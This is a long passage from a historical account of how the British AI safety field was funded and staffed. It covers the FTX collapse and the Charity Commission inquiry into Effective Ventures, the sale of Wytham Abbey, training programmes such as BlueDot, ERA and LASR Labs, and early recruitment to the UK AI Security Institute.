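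CLTR answers that donors have no influence over the outcomes of its work and must accept this in writing before they give. It says its annual reports name its funders. Before it left Effective Ventures, GovAI wrote in *Conflict of Interest* that it took no money from for-profit organisations and would refuse any gift it thought might compromise its independence. Staff with a conflict of interest had to withdraw from the relevant decision.

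These rules would stop a donor from rewriting a report. But a donor who believes that AI is extremely dangerous can fund people who already agree, without asking them for anything. An organisation that hopes to renew a three-year grant also has a reason to stay close to its donor's interests. GovAI's ties were closer still, since Cotra, who worked for Open Philanthropy, sat on its advisory board until 2024. The board's chair, Allan Dafoe, worked for DeepMind. Disclosure has also been incomplete, because GovAI's 2024 donor list includes several anonymous donors.

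The parliamentary group is a counterexample. After Baylon took over in 2022, its work shifted towards defence, Ukraine and scenario planning. She knew these subjects well, but they were some distance from the main funders' concerns, so the funders evidently didn't control the group's programme very tightly. Taking company money instead could easily have been worse. According to TIME, Jess Whittlestone, CLTR's head of AI policy, is concerned that many people in AI safety and governance work in industry, where they are vulnerable to conflicts of interest.

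Relying on so few donors is harder to defend, and GovAI has said it wants to change this. Up to July 2022, Open Philanthropy provided nearly $3 million of the roughly $3.8 million listed in the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. The June 2025 grant equalled about a quarter of GovAI's spending that year, but it followed another from Open Philanthropy in May.

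## The FTX collapse, Wytham Abbey and the charity regulator, 2022 to 2024

For most of 2022 the movement looked less dependent on Open Philanthropy because it had gained a second very large donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He was the most famous person to have taken up earning to give, an idea William MacAskill had suggested to him when he was a student at MIT. Bankman-Fried then worked at the trading firm Jane Street and, briefly in 2017, at the Centre for Effective Altruism, before making his fortune in cryptocurrency. He said he would give nearly all of it away.

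### The Future Fund

FTX's charitable foundation launched the Future Fund in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year and possibly $1 billion, and by 1 September it had awarded $160 million, according to Fortune (2022). It gave more than 100 people their own budgets, from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and usually approved the grants they proposed within 72 hours.

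By the middle of the year the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of them, worth $20 million, and building up effective altruism for 61, worth $34 million. Nearly half of the 262 were for less than $50,000, which might support one person for a few months. The fund gave people trying to get into AI safety a quick way to pay for research or study without first finding an employer.

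On 10 November 2022 the fund's staff resigned. They wrote in an open letter that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised (Fortune, 2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

MacAskill's original argument for earning to give did not justify FTX's conduct, because his response to the hit man objection had ruled out doing harm as a means to a greater good. But the argument had also encouraged people to judge a career by how much it allowed them to donate, and outsiders could see donations much more easily than how FTX was treating its customers' money. The 2023 edition of 80,000 Hours' career guide put more emphasis on avoiding harm and discussed Bankman-Fried as a cautionary tale.

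### The Charity Commission's inquiry

The charity that housed the Oxford organisations had renamed itself Effective Ventures a few months before the collapse. A claim against the charity could affect all of the organisations.

Effective Ventures reported FTX's bankruptcy to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, on 19 November 2022. According to the Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), the charity then held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and related bodies. Two of its trustees, whom the Commission did not name, also had FTX roles. Nick Beckstead, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute, was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund.

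On 2 December the trustees told the Commission that they had excluded both men from decisions about the bankruptcy. On 19 December the Commission opened a statutory inquiry, which gave it legal powers to demand documents. It said at the time that it had no indication of wrongdoing by the trustees but saw possible risks to the charity's assets, City AM reported in *Charity connected to collapsed crypto exchange FTX under investigation*.

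The remaining trustees set the FTX money aside. They also sought and got clearance from the National Crime Agency, because anyone who handles money they suspect comes from crime risks prosecution for money laundering. Later, after taking legal advice, they agreed to return it. The amounts are easy to confuse, because Effective Ventures had a separate American charity that also settled with the administrators of the FTX bankruptcy:

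| Amount | What it was |
|---|---|
| £3.3 million and $300,000 | FTX money the British charity held in November 2022 |
| $4,246,503 | What the British charity returned, shown as £3,340,021 in its accounts |
| About $22.5 million | What the American charity paid, by subtraction |
| $26,786,503 | What the two charities paid between them |

The first two rows describe roughly the same money, since £3.3 million and $300,000 came to about $4.2 million at the exchange rate of November 2022. The British charity told Civil Society that it had returned everything it received from FTX and its foundation in 2022 (*Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform's estate*, 2024). That sum was about 6% of its £55.7 million income in the year to June 2022. The two charities' combined repayment also matched everything they had received in 2022, according to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*.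 The money for it came either from FTX's own gifts or from other donors who had agreed to this use, so the projects could promise new donors that their money wouldn't go to FTX's creditors.

Effective Ventures also hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that any employee, project leader or trustee had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures kept the details private, citing confidentiality and legal privilege. The published finding therefore does not show whether anyone had other reasons to distrust Bankman-Fried and should have acted on them.

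The inquiry also dealt with a matter unrelated to FTX. On 12 February 2023 the trustees reported a safeguarding incident involving a former trustee, which had happened before that person joined the board. They investigated and found no wider pattern within the charity, but concluded that it needed clearer complaints procedures. The person resigned from their position at the charity. The Commission thought the revised safeguarding policies were generally sound but could be more robust, and gave the trustees formal advice.

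### What the Commission found

The Commission published its report on 22 May 2024. It concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" after the collapse, protected the charity's money and cooperated fully. It found no evidence that anyone had mismanaged a conflict of interest over FTX's gifts or acted against the charity's interests.

The regulator was more critical of how the charity had worked before the collapse. Beckstead's and MacAskill's dual roles made it unclear whether they were acting for the charity or the FTX Foundation. The charity gave trustees and staff no formal training on how to recognise, report or resolve conflicts of interest. Until October 2022, a month before FTX failed, new trustees didn't have to disclose potential conflicts when they joined. The charity's income tripled in the year to June 2022, but it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. It also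 had financial policies that it didn't follow or regularly review as it grew.

Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the report as having found no wrongdoing, but some members of the movement were less pleased. One replied to the announcement that it was frustrating to learn that a core organisation had lacked basic controls, given that effective altruism began partly as a criticism of ineffective charities. This complaint seems fair. The trustees responded well to the crisis, but that doesn't excuse the years in which a large charity operated without ordinary safeguards.

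The problem also went beyond FTX. City AM counted five trustees in the charity's filings, and at least three of them held positions with its funders. Two had FTX roles, and Claire Zabel worked for Open Philanthropy, the charity's main donor, where she managed its survey of people in the movement. In its general advice to other charities, the Commission warned that conflicts are more likely on small boards and where a charity deals with organisations in which its trustees have an interest.

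### Wytham Abbey

Wytham Abbey, a Grade I listed manor house just outside Oxford, was Effective Ventures' most criticised purchase. The money came from Open Philanthropy, not FTX. Open Philanthropy committed the funding in November 2021 and the charity completed the purchase in April 2022, which is why accounts give different dates.

They also give different prices. Good Ventures records two grants totalling £17,324,697, but these also covered renovation and running costs. According to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025), the charity wrote £8.6 million off the value of the house and then sold it for £6 million, so its value before the write-off was about £14.6 million. The house itself probably cost close to £15 million.

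The house was meant to host workshops, retreats and conferences, as similar venues do for the Rockefeller and Brocher foundations. Zabel investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy and drew on her 2020 survey, in which many people said that events where newcomers met experienced people had strongly influenced them. Rented venues were scarce and often cost $30,000 to $100,000 per event. Because the charity could resell the house, Open Philanthropy estimated the project's real cost in the low millions and thought it unlikely that most of the money would be lost.

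Whether the house would save money depended on how often people used it. One member of the movement suggested a rule of thumb that owning a property costs about 5% of its value a year, or £750,000 for this house. To cover that, the house would have had to replace roughly 10 to 30 rented venues a year.

When the purchase became widely known in late 2022, just after FTX collapsed, critics called the house a castle and asked why people who compared charities by lives saved per pound had bought it. Others objected that Zabel had assessed a grant of more than £10 million to a charity on whose board she sat. Defenders replied that major investors often take a seat on a company's board to oversee their money, and that she had nothing to gain personally. But Open Philanthropy could have kept her on the board and asked a colleague to assess the grant. It would have lost some of her inside knowledge,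 but that seems worth accepting for an independent judgement on a purchase this large.

In 2024 Effective Ventures decided to close and sell the venue at Open Philanthropy's request. Commenters argued at length about the reason in the replies to its *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey*. One critic thought Open Philanthropy was protecting its reputation and ignoring whether the house did enough good to justify its costs. He argued that an effective altruism organisation should not give up useful projects because they look bad, and that leaving the house empty until it sold made little economic sense. Another member replied that an organisation's reputation affects how much good it can do, so an honest calculation should include it.

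Open Philanthropy's evaluator then explained the recommendation. They had estimated three benefits: the rent saved on existing events, the events that happened only because the house was available, and any improvement in the quality of events. These benefits were worth less to Open Philanthropy than the running costs, even before counting the money tied up in the building. Bad publicity was among the ten most important considerations but not the top three, and it mattered mainly because some groups might avoid the venue. The evaluator added that the project would comfortably have met the standard Open Philanthropy used before November 2022.

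FTX's collapse was important to the decision, even though FTX hadn't paid for the house. Open Philanthropy had approved the purchase when FTX's promises made money seem plentiful, and the venue looked too expensive once those promises disappeared. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, accepted that some grants will look worse when expected funding halves. He still regretted not objecting to this one, because an "effective altruist castle" had come to symbolise hypocrisy and had hurt people who had nothing to do with it.

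Some people who used the house thought selling it was a mistake. One had held a retreat there in 2023 for AI alignment researchers and scientists working on a theory of how brains make predictions, and considered it valuable for the alignment work he cared about. Someone closely involved in buying the house admitted underestimating staffing and maintenance costs, but guessed that keeping it would have looked wise by the early 2030s.

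The charity first asked for roughly what it had paid, then cut the price on the advice of property experts. It completed the sale on 11 November 2025. Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) gives the price as £5.95 million. The charity recovered about 40% of the purchase price. Its loss of roughly £9 million was well above the low millions that Open Philanthropy had expected the project to cost. Effective Ventures said the proceeds would go to high-impact charities, including its own operations.

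### Jobs and recruitment after the collapse

The collapse first affected people with Future Fund grants. Months later, some had received nothing, and others had the money but feared they would have to repay it, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*. Open Philanthropy also became more selective, so rejected applicants had fewer alternatives. The Future Fund's totals are worldwide, so they can't show how many people in Britain gave up work on AI safety as a result.

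80,000 Hours kept its funding but lost its chief executive, Howie Lempel, who left to run Effective Ventures on an interim basis. Brenton Mayer, one of the two original one-to-one advisers, took his place. Lempel decided in October 2023 not to return, and 80,000 Hours appointed Niel Bowerman, its former AI policy specialist, as chief executive in January 2024. It later wrote that more than a year of temporary arrangements had made ambitious long-term planning difficult.

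Demand for its advice kept growing:

| Year | Applications for advice |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,193 |
| 2022 | 5,663 |
| 2023 | 7,949 |
| 2024 | 9,444 |

Applications might have risen faster without the scandal, so these figures don't show that it had no effect. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on online advertising and YouTube sponsorship between 2023 and mid-2025, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, in the same month that FTX failed, drew many more people to AI.

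Organisations that asked people to join the movement itself did worse. Giving What We Can found that the number of pledges grew about 40% more slowly in 2023 and 2024 than in the three years before. Fewer people took part in the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes over the same two years, and the centre saw a risk that the movement would enter a downward spiral after FTX. In *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), the centre's chief executive reported that participation had grown by 20% to 25% in 2025, but that damage to the movement's reputation still made some candidates nervous about communications jobs at the centre. One applicant had been reluctant to put effective altruism on her CV.

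The difference between the two sets of figures suggests that people became warier of the movement than of the careers it recommended. This reading is tentative, because 80,000 Hours had a large advertising budget and, unlike the others, offered free careers advice that students could apply for without promising a tenth of their income or calling themselves effective altruists. Some training programmes were already presenting themselves as AI safety courses and dropping the movement's name.

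### The break-up of Effective Ventures

In November 2023 the trustees decided to turn every project into an independent organisation, and announced the decision the following month. The shared charity had made it easy to start new projects, because one body could employ their staff and handle their accounts. The disadvantages were much more obvious after FTX collapsed, because one donor's bankruptcy had led to legal claims and an official inquiry that affected projects with no relationship with that donor.

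Effective Ventures expected the process to take one or two years, but it took longer:

| Organisation | Left Effective Ventures |
|---|---|
| Giving What We Can | 31 August 2024 |
| GovAI | 15 November 2024 |
| Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI | 28 February 2025 |
| 80,000 Hours | 31 March 2025 |
| Non-Trivial, which runs online fellowships for teenagers | 11 April 2025 |
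| Centre for Effective Altruism | Still inside in early 2026, aiming to leave by the middle of the year |

EA Funds, which makes grants to small projects, merged with the Centre for Effective Altruism in July 2025. That left the centre as the last project inside Effective Ventures, which expects to close in 2026 or later, after the centre leaves. The centre had 66 core staff at the end of 2025, up from 42 a year earlier, and had built its own departments for finance, law and recruitment.

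The new organisations are legally separate but still have close personal ties. When 80,000 Hours announced its boards, the directors of its main company were a deputy director at the British government's AI Security Institute, an Open Philanthropy employee who used to manage 80,000 Hours' advisers, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's chief operating officer, who had also been on the Effective Ventures board. These people know the work well, and a legal claim against one organisation should no longer endanger the others. But the break-up did little to reduce the dependence on one donor, Open Philanthropy, which still provided most of the income in Effective Ventures' last published accounts.

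80,000 Hours now concentrates on advanced AI. Giving What We Can has kept its focus on effective giving, and said when it left that its mission had not changed. Its *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) reports 10,000 people with a lifetime 10% pledge, up from 23 at its launch, and more than $500 million in recorded donations to causes from global health to AI safety. The organisation has 16 core staff and hopes eventually to have a million members giving $3 billion a year. But it can see the donations of only about 30% of its members, and has some weak evidence that many of the rest aren't keeping their pledge.

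The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, five weeks before the Charity Commission published its report. The institute's troubles had begun well before FTX's. According to its closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had stopped it raising money or hiring from 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The Global Priorities Institute, the other Oxford research centre that shared offices with Effective Ventures, has since closed too. GovAI had already left the university and survived, but graduates who wanted to start in AI safety at Oxford had lost two of the best-known employers there.

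## Training programmes drop the effective altruism name, from 2022

While Oxford was losing its research institutes, new programmes in Cambridge and London were training people for AI safety without using effective altruism in their names. The largest, BlueDot Impact, began as a course run by the student group EA Cambridge.

### A course for people who couldn't follow the reading group

In November 2020 Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge and Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at the university, discussed problems with the local AI safety reading group. Newcomers couldn't follow the papers and didn't come back, while experienced members kept having to explain the basics. Nobody had written a proper course, and the usual advice was to read everything on a specialist web forum or ask a researcher. Ngo offered to write a curriculum.

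They tried it out from January to March 2021 on ten people who led AI safety groups around the world. For a second round that summer, Erwan expected about 50 applications and got more than 250. EA Cambridge accepted 168 participants and 28 facilitators, most of them living outside Britain. The course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, borrowed its format from the movement's introductory fellowships:

- Ngo gave an opening talk on machine learning for people who knew little about it.
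- For seven weeks, participants did about two hours of reading a week and then met online for an hour and a half in groups of about five. Each group had a facilitator, and the organisers matched members by how much they already knew.
- Anyone who wanted to could then spend about ten hours over four weeks on a project.

About 120 people attended at least three quarters of the discussions, a very good rate for a free online course. The 83 who returned the feedback form had a median age of 24, and 82% were men. On average, they thought they were 10% more likely to pursue a career in AI safety than before. Some 42% had become more worried about AI, and 5% had become less worried. These answers came from half the participants, probably the keener half, who had to remember what they had thought two months earlier. One person who had been considering AI safety for five years decided against it after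 the seven-week course.

### BlueDot Impact

Jamie Bernardi took charge of the AI safety course in 2021. In *Jamie Bernardi* (2023), an article for his Cambridge college's magazine, he says he had studied physics, worked as a machine learning engineer and spent four years finding his way into the field. He was working on a safer learning algorithm with researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute and meant to continue, but the course took its place. In August 2022 he, Erwan and Will Saunter founded BlueDot Impact as a separate non-profit, with a seed grant from a foundation. The foundation was probably Open Philanthropy. Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact* dates Open Philanthropy's first support to June 2022.

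BlueDot Impact's *About us* gives these figures for its growth:

| Year | People trained | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 400 | First AI safety course under the new name |
| 2023 | 900 | Added AI governance and biosecurity; moved to London |
| 2024 | 3,500 | Raised $5 million |
| 2025 | | Began monthly courses; raised $25 million |
| 2026 | Over 10,000 in total | Moved its headquarters to San Francisco |

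The courses are still free. BlueDot Impact has 20 staff and plans to have 50 within a year. It also runs programmes in person and has awarded $12.6 million in grants to people changing careers or starting projects. It has raised $71 million altogether. Just under half of this, $35 million, had come from Open Philanthropy by the second half of 2025, according to a BlueDot job advertisement. Most of the $35 million was a three-year grant of $25.6 million, according to Good Ventures.

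The evidence on jobs is much weaker than the evidence on enrolment. In the same advertisement, BlueDot wrote that around 1,000 of its 5,000 graduates worked in "high-impact jobs". Its home page said that 25% of graduates find such roles within six months of finishing a course, but did not define them. The 1,000 probably include people in biosecurity, general government work and other fields, because BlueDot estimated in *Startup studio* that only about 2,000 people worldwide worked full-time on AI safety, and half of them would otherwise have to be its graduates. Some also had their jobs before they enrolled, since Bernardi writes that in 2023 BlueDot was teaching British officials who already worked on AI regulation. BlueDot names Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute among the employers, but gives no total for Britain.

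Some people in the field had opposed the course from the start, because teaching people about AGI might lead more of them to build it. The organisers replied that most applicants wanted to work on safety, and that after ChatGPT a small course could hardly add to the attention AGI was getting. That reply addresses the concern about publicity, but not the concern about graduates who join Anthropic or DeepMind, which are both trying to build AGI. Whether those graduates make AI safer depends on what they do there.

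### Student groups at Oxford and Cambridge

Oxford students founded a technical AI safety group one January, probably in 2022. According to *Establishing Oxford's AI safety student group*, they wanted more and better technical people to pursue careers in AI safety research. They ran talks, several rounds of the Cambridge course and supervised research projects called "Labs". Their first lesson for other organisers was that launching as part of an AI group, rather than an effective altruism group, had worked well. They later stopped endorsing parts of the post and changed their aims.

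The current group, the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI), covers governance as well as technical work. It describes its job as supporting people already in the field and introducing Oxford students to it. According to OAISI's *Current members*, co-founder Nick Marsh took leave from a degree in computer science and philosophy to work for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. OAISI also lists a committee member who studied economics at Cambridge, began worrying about AI through effective altruism in 2022 and held a research fellowship there in 2024 before coming to Oxford. So some people running the newer groups had come through the older ones.

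The equivalent in Cambridge is the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, which offers introductory courses, a six-week intensive programme and paper discussions with visiting researchers. Its most advanced programme, Mentorship for Alignment Researchers (MARS), pairs students with experienced researchers. MARS also recruits abroad. The hub invited economics students at Columbia University in New York to apply, offering to fly successful applicants to Britain for a week in July, after which they would work remotely until September on one of more than 20 projects. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub operating costs* records a grant of £164,884 to the hub for staff, events and retreats.

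EA Cambridge carried on alongside it. A shared Cambridge events calendar has listed its fellowship social next to the hub's own.

### The ERA fellowship

The other main Cambridge programme never had effective altruism in its name. Nandini Shiralkar, a student at Trinity College, started a summer research fellowship during the pandemic as part of the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative. In December 2022 the fellowship became a separate organisation, the Existential Risk Alliance, now called ERA.

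In its first summer under the new name, ERA chose 31 fellows from more than 600 applicants and brought them to Cambridge for eight weeks, according to Trinity College Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* (2023). They worked on climate tipping points, nuclear strategy and biological threats as well as AI. The fellowship now covers only AI. It lasts ten weeks and pays £10,000, plus meals and travel, according to ERA's *About the Fellowship*.

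Open Philanthropy has provided most of ERA's known funding. It supported the fellowship under its old name in March 2022, then gave £661,720 in January 2023 and £809,000 in April 2024. Longterm Wiki's *ERA* lists a further £1.88 million in 2025 for two AI fellowships and a conference.

ERA has now had more than 200 fellows. Its *Alumni outcomes* names 27 who work on risks from advanced AI, including three at the AI Security Institute and four at GovAI, though one of the four has since moved to Microsoft. Many of the others are at American organisations. ERA chose these people as its successes, so the list can't show what usually happens to a fellow.

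### London

London had far more students than Oxford or Cambridge but less organised recruitment. In 2022 Joe Hardie, who had started an effective altruism group at Sussex University, and several friends founded the London Effective Altruism Hub to organise recruitment better. Good Ventures' *London Effective Altruism Hub* records a first grant of $445,000 from Open Philanthropy that November, for effective altruism groups at four London universities and a shared office. The founders renamed the organisation Arcadia Impact about a year later.

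Arcadia still supports those groups, but its newer programmes are mostly about AI. One is a week-long intensive course on AI policy for students, and in another, software engineers work on safety projects, including the AI Security Institute's open-source testing software. A part-time research programme for students, which also covers animal welfare and global health, took about 40 people in one round.

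Arcadia's most selective programme is London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs. Participants work full-time for 13 weeks in teams of three or four, each with an experienced supervisor, and write a research paper. They receive £15,000 for living costs. Hardie told Gergő Gaspar, who interviews people running such programmes, that about 500 people had applied for one round. The programme was formerly called AI Safety Hub Labs and seems to have grown out of the early Oxford student group, which used an AI Safety Hub email address and called its own research projects "Labs". Open Philanthropy reports in *LASR Labs fellowship program* that it gave the programme £230,010.

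LASR Labs reports that 90% of its former participants have gone on to work in AI safety or security, at employers including the AI Security Institute and the London testing company Apollo Research. This is much higher than BlueDot's figure, as expected from a more selective programme. LASR applicants must pass a coding test and an interview, and Hardie said most already understood AI safety and wanted to work on it. Many had taken the BlueDot course. The programme may still have helped them a good deal, but, as with GovAI's fellowship, the figure can't show how much.

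LASR's participants work at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office that also houses Apollo and several other training programmes. According to a post on the EA Forum, eleven new AI safety organisations used it during an incubation programme in the winter of 2024–25. Arcadia's own office is smaller and cheaper, and mostly serves people who work alone. It had 191 users in its first eight and a half months at a new site in 2023, some of whom worked on animal welfare or global health.

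MATS, a research training programme based mainly in Berkeley, also had researchers in London by early 2024. Its co-director Ryan Kidd was an Australian physicist who changed career after discovering effective altruism during his doctorate, according to BlueDot Stories' *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*.

### Why the names changed

FTX's collapse came too late to explain the first changes. When BlueDot announced its new name, one of its founders wrote that they had been considering alternatives since the summer of 2021. BlueDot Impact was three months old when FTX failed, and had already discussed the clash of names with another organisation called BlueDot in August and September 2022. ERA separated a month after FTX failed, but gave practical reasons. It said that five organisations had names ending in "-ERI", that people kept confusing them, and that a new name might reach a different set of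 applicants.

Arcadia's name change is better evidence of FTX's influence, because its founders put effective altruism in the name in 2022 and took it out about a year after the scandal. They gave no reason in their announcement, but few organisations would have publicly cited the scandal, so the omission isn't strong evidence either way.

The release of ChatGPT does more to explain the programmes' growth than their change of name. Bernardi had expected AI safety to remain a niche subject well into the 2020s. Hardie said that experienced professionals became interested once AI was obviously capable and constantly in the news, and Arcadia started programmes for them. A software engineer with ten years' experience is unlikely to join a student group and discuss other causes, such as malaria prevention, before studying AI. But in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the Cambridge course had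 five times as many applicants as Erwan expected, so some people already wanted to study AI in particular.

The wish to reach that audience seems the best explanation for the early changes. The Oxford organisers said that launching within an AI group had worked, and ERA hoped its name would reach new people. The explanation also fits 80,000 Hours' 2017 finding that most people who switched to technical AI safety had heard of effective altruism without becoming active in it. Someone can learn how an AI system comes to pursue the wrong goal without having any view on tithing or future generations. This evidence is limited because it comes from organisers, who could see who joined but not who had stayed away because of the old name.

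Open Philanthropy's language changed at about the same time. It listed its first London grant under the heading of growing "the EA community". A year later, Good Ventures' *Arcadia Impact* describes a grant for "effective altruism and AI safety groups", listed under growing the community of people focused on global catastrophic risks. By 2024 the heading was "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". An organisation with one main funder would notice this, but the second grant still paid for effective altruism groups, and the grant notices don't make funding conditional on a name. Open Philanthropy probably made it easy to drop the effective altruism name rather than asking organisations to do so.

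### How much changed besides the name

The people and the money stayed largely the same:

| Programme | Before | People in charge | Open Philanthropy money | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | EA Cambridge course | Same organisers | From 2022 | AI safety, with biosecurity added |
| ERA | Existential risks initiative | Same founder | Before and after | All existential risks, then only AI |
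| Arcadia Impact | London Effective Altruism Hub | Same team | Before and after | Several causes, then more AI |

The Cambridge syllabus also stayed nearly the same between 2021 and early 2023. In 2021 participants often said they were still confused by two proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. "Iterated amplification" breaks a hard task into parts that people can check, and "debate" has AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, by a participant named Reynolds, lists a week on each proposal, along with weeks on badly specified rewards, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and governance.

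The content of ERA's fellowship changed more than its name. The fellowship was open to projects on nuclear war in 2023, but it no longer is.

The bigger change was that people no longer had to hear effective altruist arguments before they reached AI. A Cambridge student who joined the effective altruism group in 2017 would have heard the case for giving and for comparing causes, and might then have chosen AI over malaria. BlueDot's participants start with AI and may never hear the argument for ranking it first, though the people who designed and funded the course mostly accepted that argument. The movement still claims some connection to these programmes. Its main website advertises the ERA fellowship and jobs at BlueDot, and the fellowship listing, *Fellowship (Winter 2026)*, includes greater engagement with effective altruism among the benefits.

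### The Centre for Effective Altruism keeps the name

The Centre for Effective Altruism, by contrast, kept the name after FTX collapsed, even while participation was falling. Its mission since 2020 had been to build a community of students and professionals who act on the movement's principles, which would be hard to do under another name. It set up online introductory courses in effective altruism in 2021, and it says its mentoring programme for university organisers grew tenfold in 2022.

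The centre went on recruiting people to a set of principles, while anyone who only wanted to work on AI could go to BlueDot or a student AI safety group. The centre's recovery in 2025 suggests that the effective altruism name could still attract people. BlueDot was growing much faster, but its subject was in the news every day and a very large grant funded its free courses.

### More applicants than jobs

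Members of the movement have complained that it does a terrible job of telling people how hard it is to get work in AI safety. One wrote that career guides suit people who can afford months without pay while they study and apply. Another suggested that every programme should publish the odds of success.

Even before ChatGPT was released, about 650 people applied for 24 places on the 2022 fellowship that became ERA. A commenter on ERA's announcement said they knew applicants who had spent more than five hours on the form and got no feedback. The organisers replied that the form was meant to teach people about existential risk as they filled it in. One successful applicant agreed and said the hours spent reading research agendas would have been worthwhile even without a place, but admitted to being biased.

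The numbers look worse across the whole field. In an October 2026 interview published by BlueDot Impact, Erwan estimated that two to three thousand people were working full-time on making AI go well. BlueDot alone has trained more than three times that many. Over the three years to March 2026, 80,000 Hours' job board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security worldwide, or about 1,200 a year, and many required experience that an eight-week course can't provide. Some jobs don't appear on the board, and some people who take a course don't want a new job, but those two factors are far from enough to close the gap.

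BlueDot responds that the field is too small, not that there are too many trainees. It wants 100,000 people working on AI safety by 2030, about fifty times its estimate of the present number, and has been helping graduates start organisations that could employ others. In a November 2026 post, Li-Lian Ang of BlueDot told readers not to "just get a job" but to solve the problem. BlueDot also argues that the field is short of people for jobs outside research. *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, published by BlueDot Impact, says that research jobs attract dozens of qualified applicants, while jobs for programme managers, operations staff and founders often attract only a few. The job board gives this some support, since fewer than one in ten of its advertisements for leadership jobs asked for research skills.

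The point about generalists is useful advice, and it implies that the courses and fellowships have trained too many would-be researchers. The 100,000 target is less of an answer, because it estimates how many people the world needs, not how many salaries are funded. BlueDot's $12.6 million in grants would pay about 126 people $100,000 each for a year. Others in the movement responded to the complaint by saying that hiring might soon pick up and that time spent learning machine learning is rarely wasted, since other employers want it too. That is fair for engineers but much less reassuring for a politics graduate who has spent a year preparing for AI governance.

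## Staffing the government's AI taskforce and institute, from 2023

When Ian Hogarth became chair of the government's new AI taskforce in June 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology employed one researcher who specialised in the most advanced AI systems. By the spring of 2026, the organisation that grew out of the taskforce had about 250 staff, compared with 40 at GovAI at the end of 2025. People leaving the courses and fellowships could now apply for public-sector jobs that didn't depend on Open Philanthropy. Some journalists suspected that the effective altruism movement had gained too much influence over the government's AI policy.

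The organisation began as the Foundation Model Taskforce. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023 and the AI Safety Institute (AISI) that November, and has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025.

### The first recruits

Rishi Sunak's government gave the taskforce an initial £100 million and modelled it on the pandemic-era Vaccine Taskforce, according to the government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth, a technology investor, appealed on Twitter for AI specialists and safety researchers to get in touch. Somebody unconnected to the taskforce reposted the appeal and its application form on the EA Forum, in *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest*, and added that Hogarth seemed to take existential risk from AI seriously. Members of the movement therefore heard about the jobs very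 early from one another, not from the government.

Hogarth (2024) recalls in *AI Safety Institute* that he did the first hiring that July with Nitarshan Rajkumar, the department's only researcher. One person they approached said they might hire some good people but doubted they would ever get someone like Geoffrey Irving, a well-known safety researcher at Google DeepMind, who did join the following April.

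By October 2023 the taskforce was advertising engineering jobs on LinkedIn as well as through an online form. In its second progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) thanked AI researchers around San Francisco who had been telling their contacts to join. By January 2024 candidates could also apply through Civil Service Jobs, the government's ordinary recruitment site, as WiredGov's list of vacancies shows.

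Hogarth at first measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience with advanced AI, and later published headcounts:

| Date | Size |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 researcher with 3 years' experience |
| September 2023 | 50 years' combined experience |
| October 2023 | 150 years |
| February 2024 | 23 technical researchers; 168 years |
| May 2024 | Over 30 technical researchers |
| Spring 2026 | About 250 staff of all kinds |
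| Late 2026 | Over 100 technical staff |

The figure of 250 comes from a government job advertisement, the AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, and the latest figure for technical staff comes from the AI Security Institute's website. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, gives "roughly 100 employees" in May 2026, which probably includes only technical staff.

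If the 23 researchers of early 2024 accounted for all 168 years of experience, they averaged about seven years each, so a recent graduate would rarely have been competitive. Exceptions included Xander Davies, an American who joined AISI after Harvard and was leading its team of simulated attackers at 25. But most recruits had already worked somewhere else, so any connection with effective altruism is more likely to show up in their earlier jobs than in how they joined AISI.

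### Pay and hiring rules

AISI's first advertisements offered £85,000 to £135,000, when the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000, according to The Stack. Much of the money was an allowance on top of a normal government salary. AISI's 2026 *Research Scientist* advertisement offered the same range across its listed levels, so inflation had reduced the real value of the pay. At the lowest level, a base salary of £42,495 came with an allowance of at least £42,505.

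These salaries were very good for the public sector, but some recruits had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, The Star reports. Hogarth admitted that the taskforce couldn't match the companies' pay and would have to attract people with its mission. A gap that wide favours applicants who are already worried about AI, whether or not they have ties to effective altruism.

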